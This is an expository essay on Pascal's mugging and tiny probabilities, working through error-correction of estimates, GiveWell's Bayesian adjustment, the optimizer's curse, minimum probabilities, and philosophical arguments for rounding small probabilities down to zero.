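- **It follows from known facts.** The origin of the NSA's seeds was an example, and overlooking it was a computing error.
- **People can describe it but not assess it.** Engineers can easily imagine an undiscovered crack under a dam. To find out whether there is one, they have to drill.
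- **It needs an idea that nobody has had.** A search through all programs would eventually produce a description of it, along with descriptions of countless other things that fit the evidence equally well.

The ozone hole over Antarctica shows that a wrong model can be hard to tell apart from a computing error. Nabergall and colleagues mention that the hole depends on chemical reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles. A model without those reactions would not have produced the hole, however many times scientists ran it. An ideal reasoner who knew the physics of molecules could perhaps have worked out the reactions in advance, which would make the omission a computing error, but scientists learned of the hole by measuring the ozone.

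Unlimited computation could therefore put every computable possibility on the list, but the reasoner would still have to decide how probable each one is. When the evidence doesn't distinguish between possibilities, their probabilities depend on the prior, and using a different universal computer to define the prior could change the answer by a factor of a billion. In repeated trials, like the naturalist's catches of moths, the record gives some idea of how often something new turns up, but Pascal has no comparable record of beings from other dimensions.

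### How error can raise a small probability

One might expect doubts about a calculation to be a reason for taking its result less seriously. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show that when a calculation says that a disaster is extremely unlikely, doubts about it usually make the disaster *more* likely. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion is really giving the risk on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the claim that the argument is sound, the full probability is

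P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were:

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

This is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so making the report's calculation more precise would hardly change the total. Even if the report's figure were zero, the total would still be about one in a million.

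A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have strong reason to be careful, get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong.

Both sides of the argument about the fish made calculation errors. Nabergall and colleagues found that an earlier paper by Frigg and others had printed the true rule in a slightly different form. That form raises the largest one-week difference from 0.005 to 0.04, but the earlier paper still gave it as 0.005. Nabergall and colleagues then made an algebra error of their own. They put the largest difference at r = 0.5, where the two rules agree exactly, though the size they give happens to be right.

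#### Which flaws computation would fix

Ord and colleagues divide the chance that an argument is sound into three parts: the chance that its background theory is adequate, the chance that the model is adequate if the theory is, and the chance that the calculations are correct. Suppose these are 99.9%, 99% and 99%. Multiplying them gives a 97.9% chance that the argument is sound, or a 2.1% chance of a flaw. A perfect computer would remove the calculation errors and reduce the chance of a flaw to 1.1%. If the risk of disaster given a flaw is still 1 in 1,000, the probability of disaster falls from about 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is 11,000 times the report's figure.

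A second argument can lower the total risk much further. If two arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 when both are flawed and 10⁻⁹ otherwise, the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. As with the three versions of a computer program, this depends on the arguments not sharing a mistake. If both rely on the same wrong theory, the second adds little.

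Ord and colleagues consider the objection that extra uncertainty could just as easily lower a probability as raise it. That is true of moderate estimates, but when a report gives 10⁻⁹, almost any figure that might replace it will be higher. For the same reason, doubts about an argument that something is 99.9999999% certain should lower that figure.

The Freshman Apprentice applied this in a later version of his casino by setting a minimum probability for every outcome, however unlikely his model made it look. Two of the nine gamblers still made money with a minimum of 5%, one with 10%, and none with 20%. This is the opposite of rounding down to zero, and it works because the casino has to pay when an unlikely outcome occurs. Pascal, by contrast, would be paying for the chance of a prize, so a minimum probability would make him even more willing to hand over his wallet.

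#### Why the mugger's claim is different

Applied to Pascal's 10⁻¹⁶, the formula gives a total of one in a million if there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that his reasoning is flawed and a 1-in-1,000 chance that the mugger will deliver if it is. The offer is then worth a trillion happy days. The chance of delivery is doubtful, however, because the mugger's promise requires one particular story to be true. A flaw in a safety argument could more easily allow a disaster, since disasters can usually happen in many ways.

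Suppose someone thinks a tossed coin can avoid landing heads or tails only if an alien swaps it in mid-air, and gives this a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. Then they realize that the coin could also land on its edge, perhaps once in 10,000 tosses. This raises their probability of "neither heads nor tails" by a factor of about a hundred billion, but their probability of an alien swap stays at 10⁻¹⁵.

For Pascal, everything depends on how likely the mugger would be to deliver if Pascal's reasoning were flawed. The chance of a flaw is again 1 in 1,000:

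| Probability that the mugger delivers if the reasoning is flawed | Total probability |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹³ |
| 10⁻¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ |

A very detailed claim doesn't always belong near the bottom of this table. The chance that a stranger has a particular ten-digit phone number is tiny, but if the stranger tells you the number, it is probably right, because people usually know their own number and have little reason to lie about it. The mugger has an obvious reason to lie. The total would rise much only if a flaw in Pascal's reasoning made people who say such things likely to be telling the truth, and most of the ways he could be wrong about the world would not do that. Some would instead allow for beings who punish anyone who gives money to muggers.

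## Correcting the estimate for its likely error

Pascal has estimated the mugger's chance of delivering at 10⁻¹⁶. Suppose he also knows roughly how far off such estimates tend to be. He could then move the estimate part of the way back toward what he expected before making it, and move it further when the likely error is larger.

Review sites already do this. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), a post by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, compares a new restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with an older one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one more. The post borrows a formula from a beer-rating site, which in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. For the two restaurants, the formula gives:

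- New restaurant: (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13 = 3.97
- Older restaurant: (200 × 4.75 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 210 = 4.70

The ten imaginary reviews act as the prior. They outweigh three real reviews but make little difference to 200.

### A claim that counts for less as it grows

An estimate of how much good an action will do doesn't come with a number of reviews, so GiveWell's model uses the size of the likely error instead. It assumes that the values of the actions open to a person follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimate's error also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation s. Bayes' rule then gives an average of the prior mean and the estimate, with each weighted by 1 divided by its variance. For an estimate of X, this comes to

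corrected value = X/(s² + 1)

In a Pascal's mugging, the estimate is so rough that the right figure could easily be 0 or 2X. The model therefore sets s equal to X, and the corrected value becomes

X/(X² + 1)

The corrected estimate peaks at one half when X is 1, then falls, and for large claims it is just under 1/X. A claim of 10 is corrected to about 0.1, and a claim of a million to about a millionth. GiveWell finds this decline intuitive, because a threat to harm one person should carry more weight than a less plausible threat to harm 100.

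Some people would apply a flat discount instead. They might assume a 99.99% chance that a claim of a million is worthless, and so value it at 100. The model divides the claim by a trillion, which is a far larger discount than this seemingly cautious division by 10,000.

Good evidence can still establish a large claim. If n independent estimates all equal X, each with an error of X, the error of their average is X/√n and the corrected value is nX/(n + X²). When X is 10, the corrected value is about 0.1 with one estimate, 0.9 with ten and 5 with a hundred.

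### How much depends on the bell curve

The corrected value falls only because the error is assumed to grow with the claim. If the error were 10 for every claim, the corrected value would be X/101, which rises without limit as X grows. That assumption is reasonable in the mugger's case, because he multiplies a doubtful probability by whatever reward he likes, and doubling the reward doubles any error in the result.

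The assumption that true values follow a bell curve is harder to defend. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* calculates that GiveWell's prior makes a value ten standard deviations from the mean about 10²² times less likely than an average one. (Existential risks are risks of human extinction or something comparably bad.) A prior like this practically rules out huge values before anyone makes an estimate, so the estimate has little effect.

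The essay also gives an example without a bell curve. A donor is considering a donation to a centre that invents "metawidgets". The donation has a 49.99% chance of being worth nothing, a 50% chance of being worth 1 and a 0.01% chance of being worth 100, so its expected value is 0.51. An analyst then reports that it is worth 100. Half the time the analyst reports the true value, and otherwise picks one of the three values at random, so this report is four times as likely if the true value is 100 as if it isn't. The report raises the expected value only to 0.54, and the donor can more or less ignore it. But if the best outcome were worth 100,000, the same report would raise the expected value from 10.5 to about 40. The size of the correction depends on how probable extreme values are under the prior, and their probability need not fall fast enough to offset their size.

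A log-normal prior, in which orders of magnitude follow a bell curve, makes very large values much less surprising. The last column of this table uses one centred on 1, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and assumes that estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 100.

| Claimed value | Bell-curve prior, error equal to the claim | Bell-curve prior, error of 10 | Log-normal prior, error of a factor of 100 |
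|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 10 | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 9,900 | 130 |

With a log-normal prior, the error also grows in proportion to the claim, but the corrected value still rises as the fifth root of the claim. A mugger could always persuade someone with this prior by promising more, though he would have to promise 100,000 times as much to make his offer ten times as attractive.

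The 2011 post suggested that its analysis would also work for log-normal distributions if applied to the logarithms. The essay on existential risk objects that this gives the wrong average. The average of 1 and 100 is 50.5, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 10, because this method gives too little weight to the larger number. In a comment under the post, Toby Ord, who co-wrote the argument about flawed safety reports, accepted the idea of a correction but thought that neither a normal nor a log-normal distribution was right for the mugger's case.

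Karnofsky returned to the subject in 2014 and argued that thin tails aren't essential. If an estimate is so vague that it fits almost any value equally well, combining it with even a modestly informative prior gives a result close to the prior. This is correct, but it helps only if the prior itself has a modest expected value. Karnofsky's calculations used medians because the fat-tailed distributions he was working with had unrealistically high means. The median doesn't depend on how large the rare extreme values are. In Pascal's mugging, those values are the only reason to hand over the wallet, and the median gain from doing so is zero.

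#### Correcting the same estimate twice

The correction also assumes that the estimate is a raw measurement, like an average of reviews. An estimate can be right on average in two different senses:

- Among all the cases with a given true value, the estimates average out to that value.
- Among all the cases with a given estimate, the true values average out to that estimate.

A raw measurement may need correcting even if it is right in the first sense, but an estimate that is right in the second sense needs no correction because it already accounts for the prior. According to the essay on existential risk, correcting such an estimate counts the prior twice.

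It is hard to tell whether Pascal's estimate of 10⁻¹⁶ already includes this correction. He presumably chose such a low number because of what he knows about strangers and the laws of nature, and he shouldn't lower it again for the same reasons. He should correct only for what he left out, such as his record of bad guesses in similar situations.

### The optimizer's curse

People usually compare several options and choose the one that looks best, which creates a further error even if every estimate is right on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the "optimizer's curse" in 2006.

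Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes an example in which every option is worth zero and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The option with the highest estimate is therefore the one with the largest upward error. A person who picks it will overestimate its value by about 0.85 on average when there are three options, and by about 2 when there are 30.

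With tiny probabilities, the errors can be several orders of magnitude. Suppose a reasoner compares 30 equally good long shots, and the typical error in each probability is 2.5 orders of magnitude. The best-looking one will seem about 100,000 times better than it is. If more computation reduces the typical error to 1.5, the exaggeration falls to a factor of about 1,000. But the reasoner might also use the extra computation to look at more long shots. The best-looking of a million, with the same error of 1.5, would seem about 20 million times too good. Cheap computation can therefore make the curse worse. (If the errors come mostly from one wrong assumption that affects every option, they will tend to move together, and choosing among the options will add less.)

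Smith and Winkler propose correcting every estimate toward a prior before choosing. If all the options have the same prior and the same likely error, this leaves their order unchanged and only lowers expectations. Otherwise it can change the choice. A comment under Muehlhauser's essay imagines ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with a rough count of its contents. The first label is exact and reads 50. The other nine are each off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest reads 60. The commenter generated those nine labels from boxes that all held 45 coins, so someone who chose the box marked 60 would get five fewer coins than the first box held.

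### Where the prior would come from

Christian Smith, a former GiveWell analyst, objects to this remedy in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*. It may work well for an organization with many records of its estimates and their results, but donors who want to fund something new have none. Smith calls the remedy a "wrong-way reduction", David Chapman's term for a simple solution that turns out to be more problematic than the original problem.

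Smith illustrates the difficulty by guessing the chance that he will live to see whole-brain emulation, the copying of a human mind onto a computer. He first says 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. A person whose estimate moves by a factor of 100 in a few seconds is unlikely to have a well-defined prior to correct it with. Treating every possibility as equally likely doesn't generally help either, because, as Smith writes, "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution".

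GiveWell concedes much of this. The beer site gave no reason for adding ten imaginary reviews instead of one or a hundred, and when it apparently reduced the number, lesser-known beers overtook the mainstream ones at the top of its list. The right comparison for a charity that treats parasitic worms is even less clear. It could be other deworming charities, all health charities or everything people do to help others. GiveWell therefore prefers to rely on intuition, which it thinks draws on far more information than anyone could write down. Smith finds it odd to call this a Bayesian adjustment. He argues that people who really have a prior can put it into the formula, and that without one they are just thinking critically.

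Smith is right that the formula can make a guess look more authoritative than it is. But Pascal still has to answer the mugger, and taking a raw estimate at face value also assumes a prior, an extremely wide one. Smith suggests comparing several models and testing them where the results can be observed. Pascal can't test anything before he has to answer, but he can at least try several priors and see whether his decision changes.

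### Correcting the probability itself

Karnofsky applies the correction to the overall value of an action and advises against applying it to the probabilities in the calculation. He argues that general experience is a better guide to how good an action is likely to be than to how likely a particular claim is to be true.

Russell does correct the probability, and this changes how the mugger's promise affects the value of the offer. In GiveWell's model, a bigger promise makes the offer worth less. If Pascal instead corrects his probability before he hears the promise, as he did with his original credence in Bostrom's story, doubling the promise doubles the offer's value.

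#### Two types of mugger

Russell's dialogue begins with a simple case in which half of all muggers look relatively honest and, on the evidence, have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of keeping their word. The other half look less honest and have a 10⁻²⁰ chance. Pascal cannot tell the two kinds apart, so whichever kind he thinks he has met, the expected probability is the average of the two, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

Now a mugger asks Pascal for his estimate and offers a reward that makes the wallet look like a bargain, with an expected return of 1.5 wallets:

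| Pascal's estimate | Happy days offered | Value by his estimate | Value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 | 7,500 |

The correction implies, oddly, that Pascal should refuse the mugger who seems more honest and accept the offer from the one who seems less honest. This is because an unusually low estimate is probably too low, and the mugger has set the reward to match it. Pascal should also still accept the offer from Bostrom's mugger, since the correction only lowers its value from 100 happy days to 50.

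Pascal objects that if his impressions are worthless, he should ignore them and keep his prior credence. His friend Arnauld agrees, but adds that in real life Pascal has some ability to judge people. So Pascal should change his credence somewhat, though he may misjudge by how much.

#### When errors come in orders of magnitude

Russell's second case covers this middle ground. Evidential probabilities vary from one mugger to another, and their orders of magnitude follow a bell curve. Pascal's errors follow another bell curve, so he is as likely to guess ten times too high as ten times too low. Such guesses are too high on average. For example, guesses of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ average 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, nearly four times the middle value.

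The correction for this case takes three steps. Let m be the centre of the prior in powers of ten, s the prior's standard deviation, and r the standard deviation of Pascal's error.

1. Combine the prior and the estimate on the scale of powers of ten. If the estimate is 10ᵉ, the result is another bell curve, centred on (1 − w)m + we, where w = s²/(s² + r²). The weight w is the share of the variation in Pascal's estimates that comes from real differences between muggers. The variance of the new curve is (1 − w)s².
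2. Convert back to an ordinary average. When powers of ten follow a bell curve with variance v, the average probability is higher than the central one by a factor of 10 to the power 1.15v, where 1.15 is half the natural logarithm of 10. This is the adjustment that averaging the logarithms leaves out.
3. Do the same for the prior. Its mean is 10 to the power (m + 1.15s²).

Putting these together, the terms involving the variance combine neatly:

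corrected probability = (prior mean)¹⁻ʷ × (estimate)ʷ

Pascal keeps his estimates if they are perfect (w = 1) and uses the prior mean instead if they are worthless (w = 0). For values of w in between, the correction lowers estimates above the prior mean and raises those below it.

In Russell's example, the centre is 10⁻¹⁶, and the standard deviation is 2 for the prior and 3 for the error. So w is 4/13, or about 0.31, and the prior mean is about 10⁻¹¹·⁴.

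| Pascal's estimate | Corrected probability | Change | Change printed in Russell's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | cut 9-fold | cut about 5,000-fold |
| 10⁻¹² | 2.6 × 10⁻¹² | raised 2.6-fold | cut 225-fold |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | raised about 1,500-fold | none given |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | raised about 900,000-fold | raised about 1,500-fold |

The changes printed in the August 2022 draft don't follow from the distributions it describes. All three can be reproduced by using the base-10 logarithm of 2 (about 0.30) instead of the natural logarithm of 10 (about 2.30), so the cause is probably a coding error. In the draft, Pascal resists a mugger who offers a hundredfold return based on an estimated probability of 10⁻¹², but with the correct figure that offer is worth about 260 wallets and he should take it. Bostrom's original offer, based on an estimate of 10⁻¹⁶, rises in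 value from 100 happy days to about 150,000.

The slip affects how much the correction can reassure Pascal in practice, but it doesn't affect Russell's main conclusion that correcting for errors changes how large a reward has to be, and that some reward is always large enough.

#### Why the average is so much higher than the centre

In this example, a typical mugger has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest, but the average chance is about 40,000 times higher. Most of that average comes from muggers whose chance is around 10⁻⁷. These muggers are more than four standard deviations above the prior's centre, and only a few muggers in a million are that far above it.

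Nobody has any evidence about whether a bell curve describes such extreme cases correctly. If Pascal kept only the middle 95% of the prior, from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹², the prior mean would fall by a factor of about 200, to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. So the correction has the same weakness as GiveWell's model, except that here the tail raises the answer instead of lowering it. Someone could use the median to avoid the problem, which would cut an estimate of 10⁻¹² about 600-fold, but an expected-value calculation requires the mean.

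### One decision at three levels of computation

The formula can also show what more computation would do. Suppose a donor can pay 1 for a chance at a payoff of 10¹². She estimates the probability at 10⁻¹⁰, so at face value the offer is worth 100. Her prior for projects of this kind is centred on 10⁻¹⁴ with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, which makes the prior mean about 10⁻¹²·⁸. Based on the prior alone, the offer would be worth 0.14.

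Her error has two independent parts. Computing error has a standard deviation of 2 orders of magnitude and remaining error has one of 1.5, which makes a total of √(2² + 1.5²), or 2.5. As with the dam, a hundred times as much computation reduces the computing error to a tenth. If her estimate stays at 10⁻¹⁰ throughout, the results are:

| Computation | Computing error | Total error | Weight on the estimate | Corrected probability | Value of the offer |
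|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 2 | 2.5 | 0.14 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.35 |
| 100 times as much | 0.2 | 1.51 | 0.30 | 1.04 × 10⁻¹² | 1.04 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.5 | 0.31 | 1.07 × 10⁻¹² | 1.07 |

The donor should refuse the offer now, but with more computation she should accept it by a narrow margin. More computation makes her estimate more reliable, so she moves it less toward the prior. Nearly all of the gain comes from the first hundredfold increase in computation. Even with unlimited computation, the remaining error reduces the offer's worth to about a ninetieth of its face value.

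New evidence alone wouldn't be enough either. If the donor removed the remaining error but not the computing error, the offer would be worth 0.53. Each error is large enough by itself to justify a big correction.

#### What happens when the estimate moves

Keeping the estimate at 10⁻¹⁰ isolates the effect of greater reliability, but a real calculation would probably change the estimate. An estimate so far above the prior is likely to be too high, probably partly because of computing error. Before running the unlimited calculation, the donor should expect the new estimate to be around 10⁻¹²·², give or take 1.3 orders of magnitude. She would accept the offer only if the new estimate were above about 10⁻¹⁰·¹, which has a 6% chance.

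The corrected value, averaged over every result the calculation might give, is still 0.35, because if she expected it to rise, she should raise it now. More computation is therefore no reason to expect a long shot to be worth taking.

The calculation is still useful, because she can refuse if the answer is bad and accept if it is good. Having that option is worth about 0.035 to her, so she should run the calculation if it costs less than that and refuse straight away if it costs more. The cost of computing therefore matters to her decision, even though most of the estimate's unreliability may come from something else.

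#### When the prior is wider

If the donor's prior has a standard deviation of 2 orders of magnitude instead of 1, with the same centre, the offer is worth about 230 with present computation, instead of 0.35. With unlimited computation and the same estimate, its value falls to about 165. The prior mean is now about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is higher than her estimate, so trusting the estimate more lowers the offer's value.

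Changing the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 2 changes the value by a factor of more than 600, while unlimited computation changes it by a factor of three at most. Yet few people could say which standard deviation is right for an unfamiliar kind of project. Christian Smith's objection is strong here. The donor can rely on a decision that stays the same under any reasonable prior. In this example the decision depends on the prior, so she has learned mainly that she needs better evidence about how such projects turn out.

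### Setting a minimum probability

A simpler way to allow for error is never to let a probability fall below some minimum. Karnofsky describes people who think it overconfident to give any debatable claim a probability below one in a million. They may then reason that a donation which could save 10⁵⁰ lives must save at least 10⁴⁴ in expectation. Karnofsky objects that people who reason this way start out confused about a claim and end up nearly certain that the donation is overwhelmingly valuable. A very low probability need not reflect great confidence in one's model, since someone might assign it and still be ready to change it as soon as evidence appears.

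A universal minimum also breaks the rules of probability. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal’s Muggle* (2013), a mugger asks his victim whether anyone with an error-prone brain could make an astronomical number of statements and be wrong only about once. The victim admits that nobody could, but still won't pay. He replies that if people raised the probability of every claim for this reason, their probabilities would add up to more than 1.

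In a lottery with ten million tickets and one prize of $1 million, each ticket has a 1-in-10-million chance of winning. A person who treats every probability as at least one in a million would value each ticket at $1. That person would be willing to spend $10 million on all the tickets, even though they would certainly return only $1 million.

A minimum probability helped the Freshman Apprentice's casino because a bookmaker, unlike a bettor, can gain from odds whose implied probabilities add up to more than 1. This is how bookmakers normally profit.

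The same objection limits the correction formula, which can also raise small probabilities. With Russell's numbers, the prior mean is about 4 × 10⁻¹². The mugger could instead have claimed to come from the Eighth Dimension, or any other up to the trillionth. If he can come from only one of them, the probabilities of these claims can't add up to more than 1, but they would add up to about 4 if Pascal gave each claim the prior mean. A prior for a detailed claim therefore has to allow for all the equally detailed claims that would contradict it.

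A minimum probability can work for a broad group of possibilities. Pascal might reserve a 1-in-1,000 chance that he is badly wrong about how the world works, then divide it among all the ways he could be wrong. If there are a trillion of them and the mugger's story is no more likely than the rest, the story gets 10⁻¹⁵. His probabilities still add up to 1, but 10⁻¹⁵ is ten times his original credence, so he would still hand over the wallet.

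#### Evidence that someone only imagines

Yudkowsky's mugger has another argument for a minimum probability. His victim admits that he would take the mugger's claim seriously if the sky split open and revealed the mugger at the controls of the universe. The mugger replies that any evidence that could reach a human brain has a limited likelihood ratio, so the claim must already be probable enough for that evidence to make it believable. If the mugger promises enough, even that probability would justify paying him.

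Yudkowsky admits that refusing until the sky really does open is logically incoherent, but considers this acceptable for a person with limited computing power. Suppose someone gives a claim odds of one in a quadrillion and then sees evidence that favours it by a billion to one. Strictly calculated, the odds are now one in a million. A sensible person would also suspect that the original figure was a mistake, since people with well-calibrated priors should hardly ever see such strong evidence for something so improbable. They have this reason to recheck their reasoning only once they actually see the evidence, not when they merely imagine it.

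Yudkowsky accepts that only a reasoner who hasn't worked out all the consequences of its own beliefs can answer in this way. A reasoner with unlimited computation would already know what its prior implied, so it couldn't explain the gap as a miscalculation. If an observation could convince it that the mugger was telling the truth, its credence would already have to be high enough to allow for that. Otherwise, it would have to stay unconvinced even after the sky opened.

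## Deciding whether to treat the probability as zero

Correcting an estimate for its likely error changes how much the mugger has to promise, but a large enough promise will still persuade Pascal. Rounding the probability down to zero would let him refuse every promise, but he needs a better reason to round than the probability being small.

Three philosophers have proposed better reasons for treating a tiny probability as zero. Nicholas Smith argues that practical rules allow small deviations, and Bradley Monton argues that people's credences in remote possibilities are too indefinite to use. Hayley Clatterbuck builds on both in Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* (2024), arguing that evidence is often too coarse to distinguish a tiny probability from zero.

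### Smith's argument from tolerance

Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, argues that a rational person doesn't have to consider outcomes of arbitrarily low probability. The argument has four steps:

1. No rule for a practical activity requires infinite precision. In any situation, a small enough deviation still counts as following the rule.
2. Decision theory gives rules for a practical activity.
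3. One of its rules is to ignore outcomes with a probability of zero.
4. So in every decision there is some threshold above zero, and a person can ignore outcomes below it without being irrational.

Clatterbuck compares this to a builder's tolerance. If the plan calls for a board 10.5 cm wide, any width from 10.3 to 10.7 cm may do, because the fixings will still hold it. Smith claims that more precision wouldn't improve the result, not that it is impossible or would require too many resources. Just as a better saw doesn't make a 10.4 cm board useless, unlimited computation would not refute Smith.

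But whether a deviation matters depends on its effects. Changing the probability from 10⁻¹⁶ to zero lowers the expected value of the mugger's offer by 100 happy days. If Pascal doesn't care about anything less than a hundredth of a day, he can tolerate an error of only 10⁻²⁰ in the probability, which is far too small to let him treat it as zero and ignore the mugger.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains that Smith lets the threshold vary from one lottery to another, because with a single threshold people could ignore half a million separate one-in-a-million events. For a lottery with a finite number of outcomes, Smith's conclusion allows a threshold lower than the smallest of their probabilities, which would leave nothing to ignore. The conclusion guarantees that there are outcomes to ignore only for games like the St. Petersburg game, which has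 infinitely many outcomes with ever smaller probabilities.

Even there, Smith's principle permits imprecision but doesn't require it, so someone who pays a fortune to play the St. Petersburg game hasn't violated it. To criticize that person, Smith would have to show that rationality *requires* imprecision, which is harder when precision is easy, as it would be with unlimited computation. The encyclopedia also reports an objection from Yoaav Isaacs, who shows that Smith's principle, combined with another that Smith accepts, sometimes leads people to take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards.

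### Monton's argument from indefinite credences

One of Monton's arguments in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, which Clatterbuck quotes, concerns the quality of the numbers:

1. In any decision, there is an immense range of remote possibilities with extreme payoffs.
2. People are not capable of giving all of them precise, well-considered probabilities, so their credences in them are "amorphous".
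3. The expected value of an action can depend on small differences between these credences.
4. So it is best to ignore all such possibilities.

For example, suppose a mugger offers $1 billion for a wallet, and the chance that he will pay is 1 in a billion. Anyone who refuses might also meet a second mugger, who offers $2 billion. Handing over the wallet is better only if the probability that the second mugger appears and pays is below 1 in 2 billion. Few people would claim to know whether it is.

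The second step relies on human limitations. Monton writes that "as a practical matter, we aren't cognitively capable" of assigning these probabilities. An agent with unlimited computation could list every computable possibility and calculate a precise probability for each, so this step as it stands would fail for that agent. The agent would still have to choose a prior, and two ideal agents could choose priors that differ by a factor of a billion. But that problem comes from missing evidence, so it belongs to Clatterbuck's argument.

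Monton also appeals to stability. He thinks people should prefer life-changing decisions that they wouldn't have to reconsider after tiny adjustments to their probabilities. More computation doesn't affect this argument, but the argument depends on what counts as tiny. If the mugger promises 10²⁴ happy days, Pascal can cut his credence of 10⁻¹⁶ a millionfold and the offer will still be worth 100 days in expectation. The mugger can make the decision as stable as he likes against relative changes like this by promising more. But reducing 10⁻¹⁶ to zero is a tiny adjustment in absolute terms, and it reverses the decision. Anyone who judges adjustments by their absolute size has already assumed that the difference between 10⁻¹⁶ and zero is negligible.

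Monton allows an exception for a donor who has to spend a large sum quickly or lose it. Such a donor may act on amorphous credences, since that is probably better than doing nothing.

### Clatterbuck's argument from the resolution of evidence

Clatterbuck's argument covers only tiny credences that reflect uncertainty about how the world works, not known chances such as the odds of a long run of heads:

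1. Evidence can distinguish between two probabilities only if they are far enough apart. Clatterbuck calls this limit the evidence's resolution, as with a microscope. Weather forecasters may be able to distinguish a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but not 11% from 12%.
2. A rational person does not have to make distinctions that are finer than the evidence supports, and may treat probabilities within that range as equivalent.
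3. For very improbable events, the range usually includes zero.
4. So a person may treat the probability of such an event as zero when making a decision.

The first step doesn't depend on anyone's mental capacity. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga (2010) describes a stranger in the street who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste, and asks how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. Elga notes that faster computers and an upgraded brain don't seem to help, because the evidence isn't specific enough to support a precise answer.

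Computation would narrow some ranges. Amy, for example, could have done a short calculation to settle whether her package had arrived. But Clatterbuck's argument still applies to whatever uncertainty is left after the calculations, so unlimited computation would weaken it less than Monton's. The last step of Clatterbuck's argument is its weakest.

### From a range that includes zero to zero

In Clatterbuck's example, the evidence about an event is compatible with any probability from 0 to 1 in 900 million. That range includes both zero and 1 in a billion, and the first three steps give no reason to prefer one over the other.

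A person who can say how likely each value of the probability is should take the weighted average. Clatterbuck does this herself for an unfamiliar casino, where she is 50% confident that the roulette wheel is fair, which would give red a 47.37% chance, and 50% confident that it always lands on black. Her credence in red is therefore 23.68%. Similarly, someone who is 99% confident that an event is impossible and 1% confident that its chance is 1 in 900 million should have a credence of about 1 in 90 billion. The average is zero only if the person is certain that the chance is zero. Clatterbuck's conclusion therefore requires evidence too poor to support even rough weights for the different values.

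It is also unclear when the range should include zero. Clatterbuck notes that deterministic models give zero probability to everything that doesn't happen. If such a model is always among the possibilities, the range will almost always include zero, and people could round down probabilities that nobody thinks they should ignore. But a universal prior gives every computable hypothesis a probability above zero. With a 30-bit translator between two computers, the possible range for Pascal's 10⁻¹⁶ was 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁷. That range excludes zero, and even if Pascal used the lowest value, the mugger could win by promising more than 10²⁵ happy days.

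Rounding down also has to be consistent. In Monton's example, it protects the victim only if he uses zero for both muggers. If he keeps a credence of 1 in a billion for the first but uses zero for the second, he will hand over his wallet.

### Choosing a value within the range

Elga thinks that there is no good rule for acting on a range of probabilities. The argument uses two bets on a claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow:

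- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Someone who accepts both wins one and loses the other, for a guaranteed profit of $5. A person who cares only about money and knows that both bets will be offered should therefore accept at least one of them. Elga considers a person whose credence in H ranges from 10% to 80%. The table shows the expected value of each bet under different rules for choosing from that range.

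| Rule | Bet A | Bet B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest value, 10% | $12.50 | −$7.50 | accepts A only |
| Midpoint, 45% | $3.75 | $1.25 | accepts both |
| Highest value, 80% | −$5.00 | $10.00 | accepts B only |
| Any value, chosen afresh each time | −$5.00 to $12.50 | −$7.50 to $10.00 | may refuse both |

The last rule is too permissive, because it lets a person refuse a certain profit. The midpoint rule avoids this, but Elga objects that it is too strict. A person who follows it must put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. If the evidence is too vague to support a credence of exactly 45%, it is hard to see how the same evidence could support a price of exactly $45.

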